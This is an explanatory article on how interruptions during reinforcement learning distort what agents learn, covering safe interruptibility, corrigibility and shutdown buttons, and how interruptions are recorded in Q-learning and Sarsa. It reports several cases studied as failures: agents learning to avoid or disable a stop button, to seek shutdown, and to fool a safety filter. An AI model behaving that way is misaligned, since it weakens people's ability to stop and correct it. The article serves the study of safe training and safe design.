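# How interruptions during training change what an AI agent learns

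## How interruptions can spoil the teaching of a task

Reinforcement learning is a way of teaching a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. While it learns, it makes mistakes, some of them dangerous or expensive, so the people teaching it often have to stop it or take over partway. An interruption is any outside act that stops the agent or replaces its actions while it is doing a task. The agent learns from these interruptions too, so it can end up learning something other than the task.

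*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing in a box and 0.6 for a round of sorting. It rains half the time, however, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and the robot gets no reward for the trip.

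Orseau and Armstrong draw a trip as two steps, with a reward of 0 for going out and then 1 for bringing the box back. Taken literally, two rounds of sorting would earn 1.2 in the same time, and the robot ought to stay in whatever the weather. It is simpler to count each choice as one trip, which changes their figure a little and keeps their point. Let p be the share of trips that the person cuts short. Going out is then worth, on average,

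(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

With no rain, the robot's average reward for going out is 1, well above the 0.6 for sorting. With rain on half the trips, it falls to 0.5, so the robot does better indoors. The two options tie when the person interrupts 40% of trips (p = 0.4). A rise from 39% to 41% therefore switches the choice that earns the robot most from always going out to never going out, even though the reward for a box hasn't changed.

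### The robot in the terms of reinforcement learning

A state is a situation in which the agent has to choose. If we count each trip as a single step, the robot has only one state that matters, standing inside the warehouse, because every trip ends there whether the robot drives in or a person carries it. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here sorting or going out. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, here 0.6, 1 or 0. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always sort" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

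Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, set out the usual formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k times its face value. The return is the total reward of a run after this discounting,

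r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Take γ = 0.9. A robot that goes out every time and never meets rain collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Sorting for ever adds up to 6. Going out for ever, with the person cutting short half the trips, adds up to 5 on average.

Most of the relevant algorithms use Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return an agent expects from taking that action and then following some policy. Suppose the robot follows the best policy afterwards. In a dry country, going out now has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and sorting once and then always going out has a Q-value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. In the rainy country, the best policy is to sort, so going out once and then always sorting has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, against 6 for sorting straight away. The gap is only 0.1,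 but an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will sort every time.

The robot has to estimate these numbers from its own trips, so it must sometimes try the action that currently looks worse. On-policy learning estimates Q-values for the behaviour the agent actually follows, including these experiments, while off-policy learning estimates them for a different behaviour, usually the best one. If the robot is in a dry country and tosses a coin to choose between its two actions while it learns, it averages 0.8 per choice, for a return of 8. An on-policy learner arrives at Q-values of 8.2 for going out and 7.8 for sorting, because these values assume that the coin-tossing continues. An off-policy learner learning from the same trips arrives at 10 and 9.6. Both rank going out first, so the difference is harmless here.

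The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning may matter when people interrupt training. A person who takes over changes the behaviour that the agent follows, and an on-policy learner can absorb that interference into its Q-values. An off-policy learner can leave it out, at least in principle. But in the warehouse example, if an interrupted trip is recorded as "went out, earned 0", both kinds of learner conclude that trips are worth 0.5, because the zero looks like an ordinary consequence of going out. Knowing that an algorithm is on-policy also isn't enough to predict how it responds to interference. Langlois and Everitt showed that one version of Sarsa, a common on-policy algorithm, ends up ignoring changes to its actions, as the off-policy algorithm Q-learning does, while another version adapts to them.

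The distinction also matters to robot builders for practical reasons. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that off-policy methods can reuse experience from earlier versions of a policy or from other sources, while every new trial on a real robot takes time and supervision and wears out the hardware. Some of the stored experience will contain interruptions, because people often take over when a robot makes a mistake.

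### Adapting to interruptions and misreading the situation

Interruptions can spoil the teaching in two ways. The agent may adapt to the interruptions it expects and learn a policy for a world that includes them. Or it may misread its situation, because its own actions no longer explain what has happened.

The warehouse robot learns to avoid interruption by staying where nobody will need to fetch it. Orseau and Armstrong worry about a more serious case, in which an agent expects reward from a harmful course of action and learns to disable the red button that would stop it. Experiments have already produced somewhat similar behavior. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which people trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

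An agent can also adapt by seeking interruptions. Suppose the warehouse gives the robot some reward for each trip that the rain ruins. If that reward is exactly 1, rain makes no difference to the robot's total. If it is 1.2, a wet trip brings more reward than a dry one, and a robot that can detect the weather would benefit from waiting for clouds. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward to make a press less likely, assuming some action can do that. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely. They point out that too high a reward could be very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button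 might do harm on purpose so that somebody presses it.

An agent may also give up the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander with emergency stops, which are interruptions that end the run without showing a better action. The supervisor stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, an existing method that trains agents only to avoid interruptions, learned to stay away from the ground. This is a harsher test than the warehouse, because the lander received no reward for landing and the stops were its only feedback on the task. Still, it shows that an agent can learn to avoid interruptions without learning the task.

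An agent can misread its situation without calculating anything about future interruptions. This is clearest with an override, an interruption in which a person or another controller temporarily acts in the agent's place. The moment when control returns to the agent is called handback. Suppose the warehouse robot has no position sensor and estimates its location from its own movements. It has just driven ten metres into the yard when somebody picks it up and sets it down beside the shelves. If the robot has no information about being lifted, it will still estimate that it is in the yard, and its first move after handback may be one that would make sense there.

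*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic version with a simulated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft has to reach a destination through moving traffic, and it sees only part of the scene. Information about the destination, for instance, is available for five time steps and then missing for the next forty. A policy without memory succeeded only about one time in ten, even with just three other aircraft around. So the researchers used a recurrent network, which carries forward a hidden state, an internal summary of what the network has seen so far.

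During an override, the network keeps proposing turns that the aircraft does not make. Its hidden state also keeps updating, on observations that result from the supervisor's manoeuvres. Conrad and colleagues measured the effect by running pairs of flights with the same starting positions and the same random traffic, one with an override and one without. In about 15% of pairs, the interrupted flight collided after handback and the uninterrupted one did not. They had excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the first 15 time steps after it, so that collisions caused by a supervisor's bad final manoeuvre would not be attributed to the policy. Part of the harm arose because the override had changed the aircraft's position, but they traced another part to the hidden state itself. These problems occurred even though the policy had been trained with overrides.

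The same confusion can also affect learning. If the network proposes a left turn but a pilot turns right and avoids a collision, a poorly designed training procedure would credit the left turn. To prevent this, Conrad and colleagues gave no direct credit or blame to the network's proposed actions on interrupted steps.

An agent can have either problem without the other. The warehouse robot that stays indoors may track its location perfectly, and what it has learned about rainy trips is accurate. The aircraft may have learned exactly the right goal and still turn the wrong way. Fixing one problem therefore does not necessarily fix the other. An algorithm that ignores interruptions when it estimates Q-values does not solve the problem of hidden state after handback, and a robot with perfect memory of being carried indoors may learn even faster that going out is unproductive.

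### Why a correct reward does not help

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer got the reward right. Many well-known failures in reinforcement learning do come from bad rewards, and they mention one, an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In the warehouse, however, a box from outside is worth more than a round of sorting, and the rewards reflect that. The interruption changes what happens after the robot goes out, and the robot learns from that experience just as a good learner should.

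The teacher could compensate by raising the reward for a box to 1.3. If half the trips were interrupted, going out would then be worth 0.65, and the robot would go out again. But the right reward would depend on the rain and on how quickly the person reaches for the off switch, so someone would have to retune it whenever either changed, and it would no longer measure what a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted trips, which seems more promising, is also likely to introduce a bias.

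The problem is easy to miss because nobody gets hurt, the robot stays dry, and the person no longer has to run outside. A teacher who judges progress by the number of interruptions would see it fall to zero and might conclude that the lesson had worked. Meanwhile, the warehouse loses 0.4 each time the robot could have made a dry trip but didn't. The mistake also tends to persist, because a robot that has stopped going out collects no evidence that the rain has stopped, unless its training forces it to keep trying. Orseau and Armstrong list lack of exploration among the main ways frequent interruptions interfere with learning.

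In the aircraft example, the interruption itself may succeed completely. The supervisor sees a hazard, takes over, steers clear and hands back control. If the aircraft then collides with something else half a minute later, improving the reward would not help much, because the reward already correctly penalises collisions and the network is acting on a partly wrong estimate of the situation. Testing only on uninterrupted flights would not reveal the weakness, because the policy may have an excellent record on them.

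### Where the question came from

The earliest work behind this question concerned machines far more capable than a warehouse robot. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI guarded by a person with a detonator and asked how to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the idea to agents whose goals people want to change later. He argued that an off button alone offers limited protection, because a capable AI would probably work out that the button exists and plan around it. He proposed adjusting the agent's values with compensating terms, so that it would neither resist a change to its goals nor try to cause one.

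In the same year, Soares and colleagues named the wider aim corrigibility. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, including attempts to switch it off. They used the shutdown button as a small test case and tried several ways of writing down goals that would pass it. They reported that none met all their requirements.

Orseau and Armstrong applied one part of this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn to avoid a button without understanding what it is. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), earlier work on indifference dealt with people changing an agent's goals, whereas their paper dealt with people intervening in its everyday behaviour. They wanted an agent that learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

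This makes sense only if the interruptions lie outside the task, and Orseau and Armstrong thought that agents go wrong because interruptions look to them like part of it. They proposed leaving the agent's observations alone and temporarily replacing its behaviour, as though it had chosen to act differently for a while. But the teacher has to decide whether the rain is outside the task. If the climate will never change and somebody will always run out with a towel, a trip is worth 0.5 and the robot is right to stay in. If the warehouse is about to build a roof over the yard, staying in is the wrong behaviour for the robot to have learned.

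## Deciding what an interruption means and how to record it

The warehouse robot learns from a record of each trip that contains its state, its action, the reward, the next state, and a flag for whether the run is over. When somebody carries the robot in from the rain, the teacher has to decide what to record based on why that person intervened.

An interruption may have nothing to do with the task, as when rain stops the robot. It may mean that the robot was doing something wrong, as when an operator hits the emergency stop because the robot is about to drive off the loading dock. Or it may be a known limit, such as the warehouse's closing time. A robot still out in the yard at closing time hasn't brought its box in, so it should plan its trips to finish before then. All three interruptions can look the same to the robot, which may detect only that it has stopped moving.

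### Finding out why somebody stepped in

It helps to decide what each kind of interruption means before the run starts. *WildOS* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects outdoors, distinguishes two kinds. If the robot spends more than 60 seconds within a 10-metre radius without getting closer to its goal, the operator drives it about five metres along the route it failed to take and hands back control. The run continues, and the assisted stretch counts towards its time and distance. If the operator has to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the whole run counts as a failure.

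Some runs stop for reasons unrelated to the robot's choices. During one test in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the perception system went down. The researchers then decided to count runs with a perception connection error as inconclusive. Because a rule adopted after the event can look suspect, they also rechecked all their earlier results under it, and none changed.

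What a stop means can also depend on who makes it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel, and everyone watched the same pre-recorded run until they did, so differences in timing came from the people. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. A novice may therefore stop a robot that would have recovered. If the teacher records every stop as a mistake, what the robot learns will depend partly on who supervised it.

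A detailed log lets the teacher revise the interpretation later. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets, fixed fallback behaviour and any intervention that keeps an attempted action from reaching the robot.

### One update by hand

Suppose the robot takes an action, earns nothing yet, and arrives in a state worth 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot's current estimate for the action is 0.72, which is exactly right (0.9 × 0.8). At that moment somebody interrupts. Q-learning moves the old estimate towards a target, by a fraction called the learning rate, here 0.5:

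new estimate = 0.5 × old estimate + 0.5 × target

The target is normally the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. How the teacher records an interruption changes this target. The last column below gives the value the estimate would approach if the same thing happened every time.

| How the teacher records the interruption | Target | New estimate | After many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
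| The task ended | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| The task ended, with a penalty of 1 | −1 | −0.14 | −1 |
| The run was cut short | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The run was cut short, with a penalty of 1 | −0.28 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| The teacher deletes the step | none | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Recording an interruption as an ending halves the estimate, even though nothing bad happened and the robot received no penalty. This is because an ending means that no more reward can follow, which is true if the robot has finished its task or broken itself, but not if somebody merely picked it up.

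Cutting the run short and deleting the step give the same number here only because the estimate was already right. If the estimate had started at 0, cutting the run short would have raised it to 0.36, while deleting the step would have left it at 0. Deletion discards the information that the robot reached a good state before the interruption.

Recording an ending can also make an action look too good. In a task that penalizes every step, most states have negative values, so replacing the next state's value with zero raises the action's estimate. If the next state is worth −0.8 and the current estimate is −0.72, recording an ending raises the estimate to −0.36. The agent could learn to seek interruptions even though the teacher never rewarded them.

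### Endings and cut-offs

Researchers ran into this problem with time limits. They commonly stop a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps and start it somewhere else, so that it gets varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that many of them then recorded the time-out as an ending. Their rule sets the target to

- r, at a true ending of the task;
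- r + γV(s′), in every other case, including time-outs,

where r is the reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Using an estimate of the future in this way is called bootstrapping. They note that the rule applies to a run that stops early for any reason outside the task, so it covers the rain as well.

If the limit is part of the task, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends recording it as an ending and including the remaining time in the agent's state. Otherwise, two situations that look the same to the agent, one with an hour left and one with a minute left, can have different values, and the agent learns an average of them. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and -1 on every later step. If the agent can see the remaining time, it can learn to wait and jump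 on the last step. If it can't, the best it can do is never jump, unless the run is only one step long.

They also trained three agents on the same small grid, with a goal worth 50 in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The first agent had no clock and treated time-outs as endings. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. The second had a clock and went to the nearest goal if there was time, but otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy if the limit is real. The third still counted the reward it expected after a time-out and always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the limit exists only in training. All three agents faced the same interruptions, but recording them differently led to three different policies.

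The effect is just as clear in a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Pardo and colleagues trained one version in runs of only 200 steps but treated the time-outs as cut-offs, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Another version, which had a clock and a real limit of 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward at the end for extra distance, which is useful in a race but bad for a robot that has to keep going.

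Mislabelled time-outs do more harm when the agent learns from stored experience. Where an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaves, so old records stop matching new ones as it improves. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier result in which Q-learning got much worse as its store of experience grew. When they treated the time-outs as cut-offs, the agent learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

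Software now makes this distinction, but it is still easy to get wrong. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up reinforcement learning calculations, uses a next-state value of zero for an ending and a separately supplied value for a cut-off. It needs the separate value because the next entry in the stored data belongs to a different run. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, describes a similar problem in a simulator that, by default, reports the state after the reset when a run times out. In the warehouse example, the software would then value a trip into the yard by the place where the person put the robot down. Storing the state from just before the reset fixes this. Storing an estimate of that state's value would be simpler, but with an off-policy method the estimate becomes outdated as the agent learns, so the software should recompute it each time it uses the record.

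Collisions are a harder case because the robot causes them. *ReBound* (2026), on fast driving, shows that an agent which treats each collision as an ending learns the return only up to the first collision. If the car can drive on afterwards, the estimate leaves out all the reward it would still have earned. This omission acts as a penalty for colliding, which a teacher may want, but the size of the penalty depends on how much reward the car stood to earn, which nobody chose.

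Pronovost and colleagues measured how strong this accidental punishment can be. They gave their lander a prior policy, meaning the policy an agent has before it learns from interruptions, and continued its training with emergency stops that carried no penalty. The lander should have kept this policy, but when they recorded the stops as endings, it learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. They therefore record a stop as a cut-off with a penalty, as in the fourth row of the table.

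Recording an interruption as a cut-off works only as well as the estimate of what would have happened next, and sometimes there isn't one. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, studied recorded trials of robot arms in which the only reward came from finishing the task. People stop such trials by hand when they take too long, and in the data a robot that needed another minute looks just like one that would never have succeeded. Their method first assigns values to the states in successful trials, based on the number of steps left before success. If a timed-out trial passes through a similar state, the method gives that state the same value and gives the steps leading up to it discounted values. A trial counts as a complete failure only if it never resembles a successful one. In two simulated tasks and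 one cloth-folding task, this reduced the bias against timed-out trials compared with two standard methods. The method depends on a good test of similarity, and it also gives some credit to trials that reached a promising state and then really failed.

### Penalties and forced actions

A penalty suits an interruption that means the agent was doing something wrong. But the teacher has to choose the size of the penalty, which becomes part of the reward the agent learns to maximise. A penalty of 100 for entering the yard in bad weather would also keep the robot indoors when the weather is much better.

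The teacher also has to trust the supervisor to stop the agent at the right times. Pronovost and colleagues tested two kinds of mistake using their own training method, which penalises stops while keeping the agent close to its prior policy. When the simulated supervisor missed 80% of the steps that called for a stop, the agent still succeeded 99% of the time. When a good run of normal length had an 80% chance of a mistaken stop, the agent succeeded 92% of the time, and when that chance rose to 99%, it succeeded only 61% of the time. A missed stop only lowers the average penalty, while a mistaken one also cuts the run short, so the agent gets less experience of the later parts of the task. An overcautious supervisor may therefore harm learning more than an inattentive one, at least in a simulator where crashes have no real consequences.

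An override adds another question, because there are now two actions to choose from. Suppose the robot tries to drive off the dock, and a safety controller turns it into an aisle instead. The teacher could record that driving forward led to the aisle, or that turning did. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four possible records:

- the action the agent proposed, with the reward that followed;
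- the proposed action, with a penalty added;
- the action the controller carried out;
- two entries, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the action carried out.

The first record is accurate as long as the controller stays switched on, because proposing to drive forward then lands the robot in the aisle. Without the controller, the same action sends the robot over the edge. The third record is accurate either way, because it describes what turning does. Krasowski and colleagues expect the first to suit on-policy methods, since the proposed action came from the agent's current policy, and the third to suit off-policy methods, which can learn from actions the agent didn't choose. A teacher can also mask the step, giving the proposed action no credit or blame, as Conrad and colleagues did with their aircraft.

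In experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small simulated drone, training improved when the agent was penalised each time a safety controller stepped in. The controller stepped in only when it could not verify that an action was safe, so its interventions carried information about the action. Rain gives no information about the robot's action, so this result is no reason to penalise the robot for getting wet.

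The third record also fits Orseau and Armstrong's proposal to treat interruptions as forced actions, because an off-policy learner can estimate the forced action's value correctly and still prefer another action.

### What goes wrong when the teacher deletes runs

Deletion is tempting because it seems to make no claim at all. If the interruption wasn't part of the task, why keep it?

Suppose the robot tries a short cut past the loading dock ten times. Five times it gets through and earns 1. The other five times it is about to go over the edge, which would cost it 1, when somebody stops it. The teacher deletes the five interrupted runs, and the remaining five average 1. Without the person, the average would have been

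(5 × 1 + 5 × (−1)) / 10 = 0.

The robot will choose the short cut, even though a safe route worth 0.5 should be clearly better. The more accidents the supervisor prevents, the worse this problem gets, because prevented accidents don't appear in the data.

Orseau and Armstrong support their warning about deletion with a short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent chooses between action b, worth γ/2, and action a, worth γ/3. Action a leads to a state from which the agent moves at random to one of two others, and somebody interrupts it whenever it reaches the worse one. If the teacher deletes the interrupted runs, the agent concludes that it always reaches the better state, and its estimate for a doubles to 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for a rises from 0.3 to 0.6, above b's 0.45, so the agent now prefers the action that gets it interrupted more often. The bias can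 remain even if a few interrupted runs are left in the data.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) brings to reinforcement learning a distinction statisticians use when patients drop out of medical studies. Missing data are ignorable if the recorded data fully explain why they are missing, and nonignorable if the reason depends on the missing outcome itself. In a simulation with 1,000 runs, discarding incomplete data gave an average error of −0.03 when the chance of dropping out depended on earlier, recorded rewards, and −0.61 when it depended on the next reward, which was not recorded. In the second case, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90% of the time with 500 runs but only 82% with 1,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

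Rain can be either kind of interruption. If it comes at random, the dry trips are a fair sample, and deleting the wet ones gives the robot the correct value of 1 for a dry trip. But longer trips are more likely to be rained on. If distant boxes are also worth less, the dry trips will make going out look better than it is, unless the robot's state includes the distance, so that it learns separate values for near and far. Wang, Xu and colleagues stress that it is impossible to tell from the data alone which case applies. The teacher has to know something about the weather and the boxes.

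They correct the bias by giving more weight to the kept data that were most likely to go missing. Suppose the person at the dock catches only four of the five accidents. The kept runs are then five successes and one loss, with an average of about 0.67. Each accident had a one-in-five chance of staying in the data, so the remaining loss counts five times, and the weighted average is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0, which is correct. In their simulation, this method cut the average error from −0.61 to about −0.02 or less. But the teacher must know or estimate those chances, which takes extra information about why data went missing. And if the person catches all five accidents, as in the original example, there is no loss left to reweight.

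### When several agents learn together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which deletion repairs the learning. Two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, with Adam in the first and Bob in the second. Both cars earn reward for going fast and lose some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, while Bob never intervenes. But Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the faster trip outweighs the small penalty for tailgating. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he can't, because Bob's car is too close.

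Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car. It learned from Adam's interruptions, so making each car safe against its own interruptions would not have helped.

Orseau and Armstrong call a single agent safely interruptible if it ends up acting as well as if nobody would interrupt it again. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and many learning algorithms never settle on a best policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which applies to each step of learning instead of the final result. It requires the agents to keep trying every action in every state, even as the probability that they obey an interruption rises towards 1. It also requires that, given the current Q-values, the state and the action, this probability not affect how the Q-values change.

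Whether a group of agents meets the second condition depends on what they can observe. Joint-action learners observe what every agent did and keep a Q-value for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one value for "I keep my distance and Adam's car brakes" and another for "I keep my distance and Adam's car drives on". Adam's interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but not what follows from it. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such learners have the property if they explore enough and their update rule does not depend on the interruptions, which is true of Q-learning but not of ordinary Sarsa.

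The table of values grows quickly, however. Ten cars with five actions each have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, in every state. Each car must also still choose its own action, and if it does so by predicting what the others will do, the interruptions can affect its choices again through those predictions.

Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, five per car in this example, and treat everyone else as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues used a simple game to show that these learners lack the property. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it plays 0 on 10% of turns. When the first agent plays 0, it therefore earns the reward 10% of the time. If someone forces the second agent to play 1 half the time, that rate falls to 5%, and the first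 agent cannot detect the cause.

The fix is to send every agent a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and to delete the step if one was. In the game, this leaves only the steps on which the second agent chose its own action, and the success rate returns to 10%. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that independent learners with this signal regain dynamic safe interruptibility, under the same conditions on exploration and the update rule.

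Deletion works in their model because the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and comes before the outcome. Once the state and everyone's actions are known, the interruption signal adds no information about what happened next. They show that the guarantee fails if people can label steps as interrupted according to where the agent ended up, since the agent may then conclude that some states are unreachable. Adam meets the condition if he brakes because of his speed and Bob's distance, which the cars can observe. If he brakes because he has spotted ice that the cars' sensors miss, the deleted steps are disproportionately the icy ones, and both cars will learn to underestimate the road's danger.

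The proof assumes a finite number of states and a table of values, and it covers single steps of learning, not the behaviour the agents end up with. Interruptions can still push the agents into some states more often than others, which may affect which pattern of behaviour they settle into if several are stable. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a related problem with neural networks, which may overfit to the states where interruptions tend to leave the agent.

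Their approach also suggests a better record for the robot at the loading dock. If the robot can recognise the edge as a state, the teacher can delete only the interrupted step, keep the step that led to the edge, and treat the run as truncated there. The value of the short cut then depends partly on the value of being at the edge, which the robot learns when nobody steps in. If somebody always steps in, the record will include the loss only if the teacher adds it as a penalty.

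## Training an agent to act as if it will not be interrupted again

Recording interruptions as forced actions keeps the record accurate, but an agent can still learn from that record to avoid places where people interrupt it. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its Q-values. Orseau and Armstrong found update rules that prevent this and proved that they work under certain conditions. Those conditions require some of the interruptions that people ask for to fail while the agent is learning.

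Interruptions don't affect what the agent learns if it can finish learning first. The teacher can let it find the best policy without interruptions, switch off learning, and then add the stop button. Interruptions are harder to handle if the agent is still learning when they happen.

### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three quantities:

- I(s) shows whether state s calls for an interruption. It is 1 if, say, the operator has pressed the button or a sensor has detected the edge of the loading dock, and 0 if nothing is wrong. It can also lie in between.
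- θₜ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect at time t.
- σ is the interruption policy, the behaviour imposed on the agent for the time being, such as standing still or backing away from the edge.

If π is the agent's own policy, the behaviour it actually follows is a mixture of π and σ:

β(a | s) = θₜ I(s) σ(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that π picks action a in state s. Suppose the robot is at the edge of the dock, its own policy would drive forward 70% of the time, and the interruption policy always backs away. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the robot drives forward 0.1 × 70% = 7% of the time and backs away the other 93%.

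θ applies after the operator has pressed the button and the signal has arrived, when the agent's own software draws a random number to determine whether the interruption happens. It does not measure how careful the operator is.

### What the agent should end up doing

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted the agent, the policy eventually does as well as the best possible policy would from that point on if nobody interrupted again. They also require θ, the probability that the agent obeys a request to interrupt it, to rise towards 1, so that in the long run the agent obeys practically every request.

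In symbols, let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t while the agent followed the mixture β. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest expected return anyone could get from there without further interruptions, and V^π(hₜ) the expected return of the agent's own policy from there, also without interruptions. Then π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every σ, there is some sequence θₜ → 1 for which

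V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

This is a strong requirement because it must hold for every I and every σ. The operator may interrupt anywhere and impose any behaviour, even a stupid one, and the agent must still learn the task. The designer may, however, choose θ to suit the scheme. Both values start from the same history, so the policy isn't penalised under the definition if an interruption has left the robot in a bad place.

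The definition asks nothing about how much reward the agent collects while the interruptions continue. That turns out to be a real sacrifice.

### An agent that counts interruptions settles for less

Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take action b, which gives no reward.

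Without interruptions, the best policy is to take a every time:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now suppose that somebody always asks for an interruption in state 2, and that it takes effect at least half the time. The first action still earns 1. The second earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if every later step earned the full 1, those steps would add only 0.5, so the total can't exceed

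1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75,

and further interruptions push it below that. Taking b for ever in state 1 is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually get therefore chooses b. It never enters state 2, so nobody ever interrupts it. It forgoes 0.2 at every point in the run, so it fails even the weaker version of the definition.

A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing a, so while the interruptions continue it earns less than 1.75 when it could have earned 1.8. Accepting the lower reward makes sense only if the interruptions are outside the task.

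### Three update rules

Q-learning, Sarsa and a variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa all use the same basic update. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent sets

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (value of the next state)],

where α is the learning rate. The rules differ only in the value they use for the next state.

Suppose the agent's Q-values are already correct for a world without interruptions and, to keep the numbers simple, that its own policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value. In state 2, the Q-values are 2 for action a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for action b. The agent takes a in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where half the interruptions take effect.

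| Rule | Value used for the next state | Target if left alone | Target if interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest Q-value there | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes there | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Safe Sarsa | the Q-value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The interruption affects Sarsa's update through that one term. When somebody forces b in state 2, Sarsa uses b's low value there to update the value of the action that led to state 2. Action b in state 1 has a Q-value of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so an average target of 1.75 for a is low enough to make a look worse, and Sarsa gradually shifts towards staying put.

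Safe Sarsa replaces the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The agent doesn't carry out this action; it only looks up its Q-value. If the policy still makes some random choices, it will sometimes pick b, and if a tenth of its choices were random, the average target would be 1.975. The small loss comes from these random choices and disappears as they become rarer.

All three rules still update the Q-value of the forced action, b, not the action the agent proposed. An implementation can easily get this wrong. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained Rainbow, an elaborate relative of Q-learning, in a corridor where an interruption held the agent in place half the time. The agent could prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow did not press the button, as the theory predicts, but only after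 the researchers changed their code to update the action carried out ("up") instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left"). With the original code, it would have learned that moving left often fails.

Rainbow also had to be limited to updates that look one step ahead. Many practical versions of Q-learning add up the rewards from several steps before they use an estimate from the table, and those rewards depend on what the agent actually did, including during interruptions.

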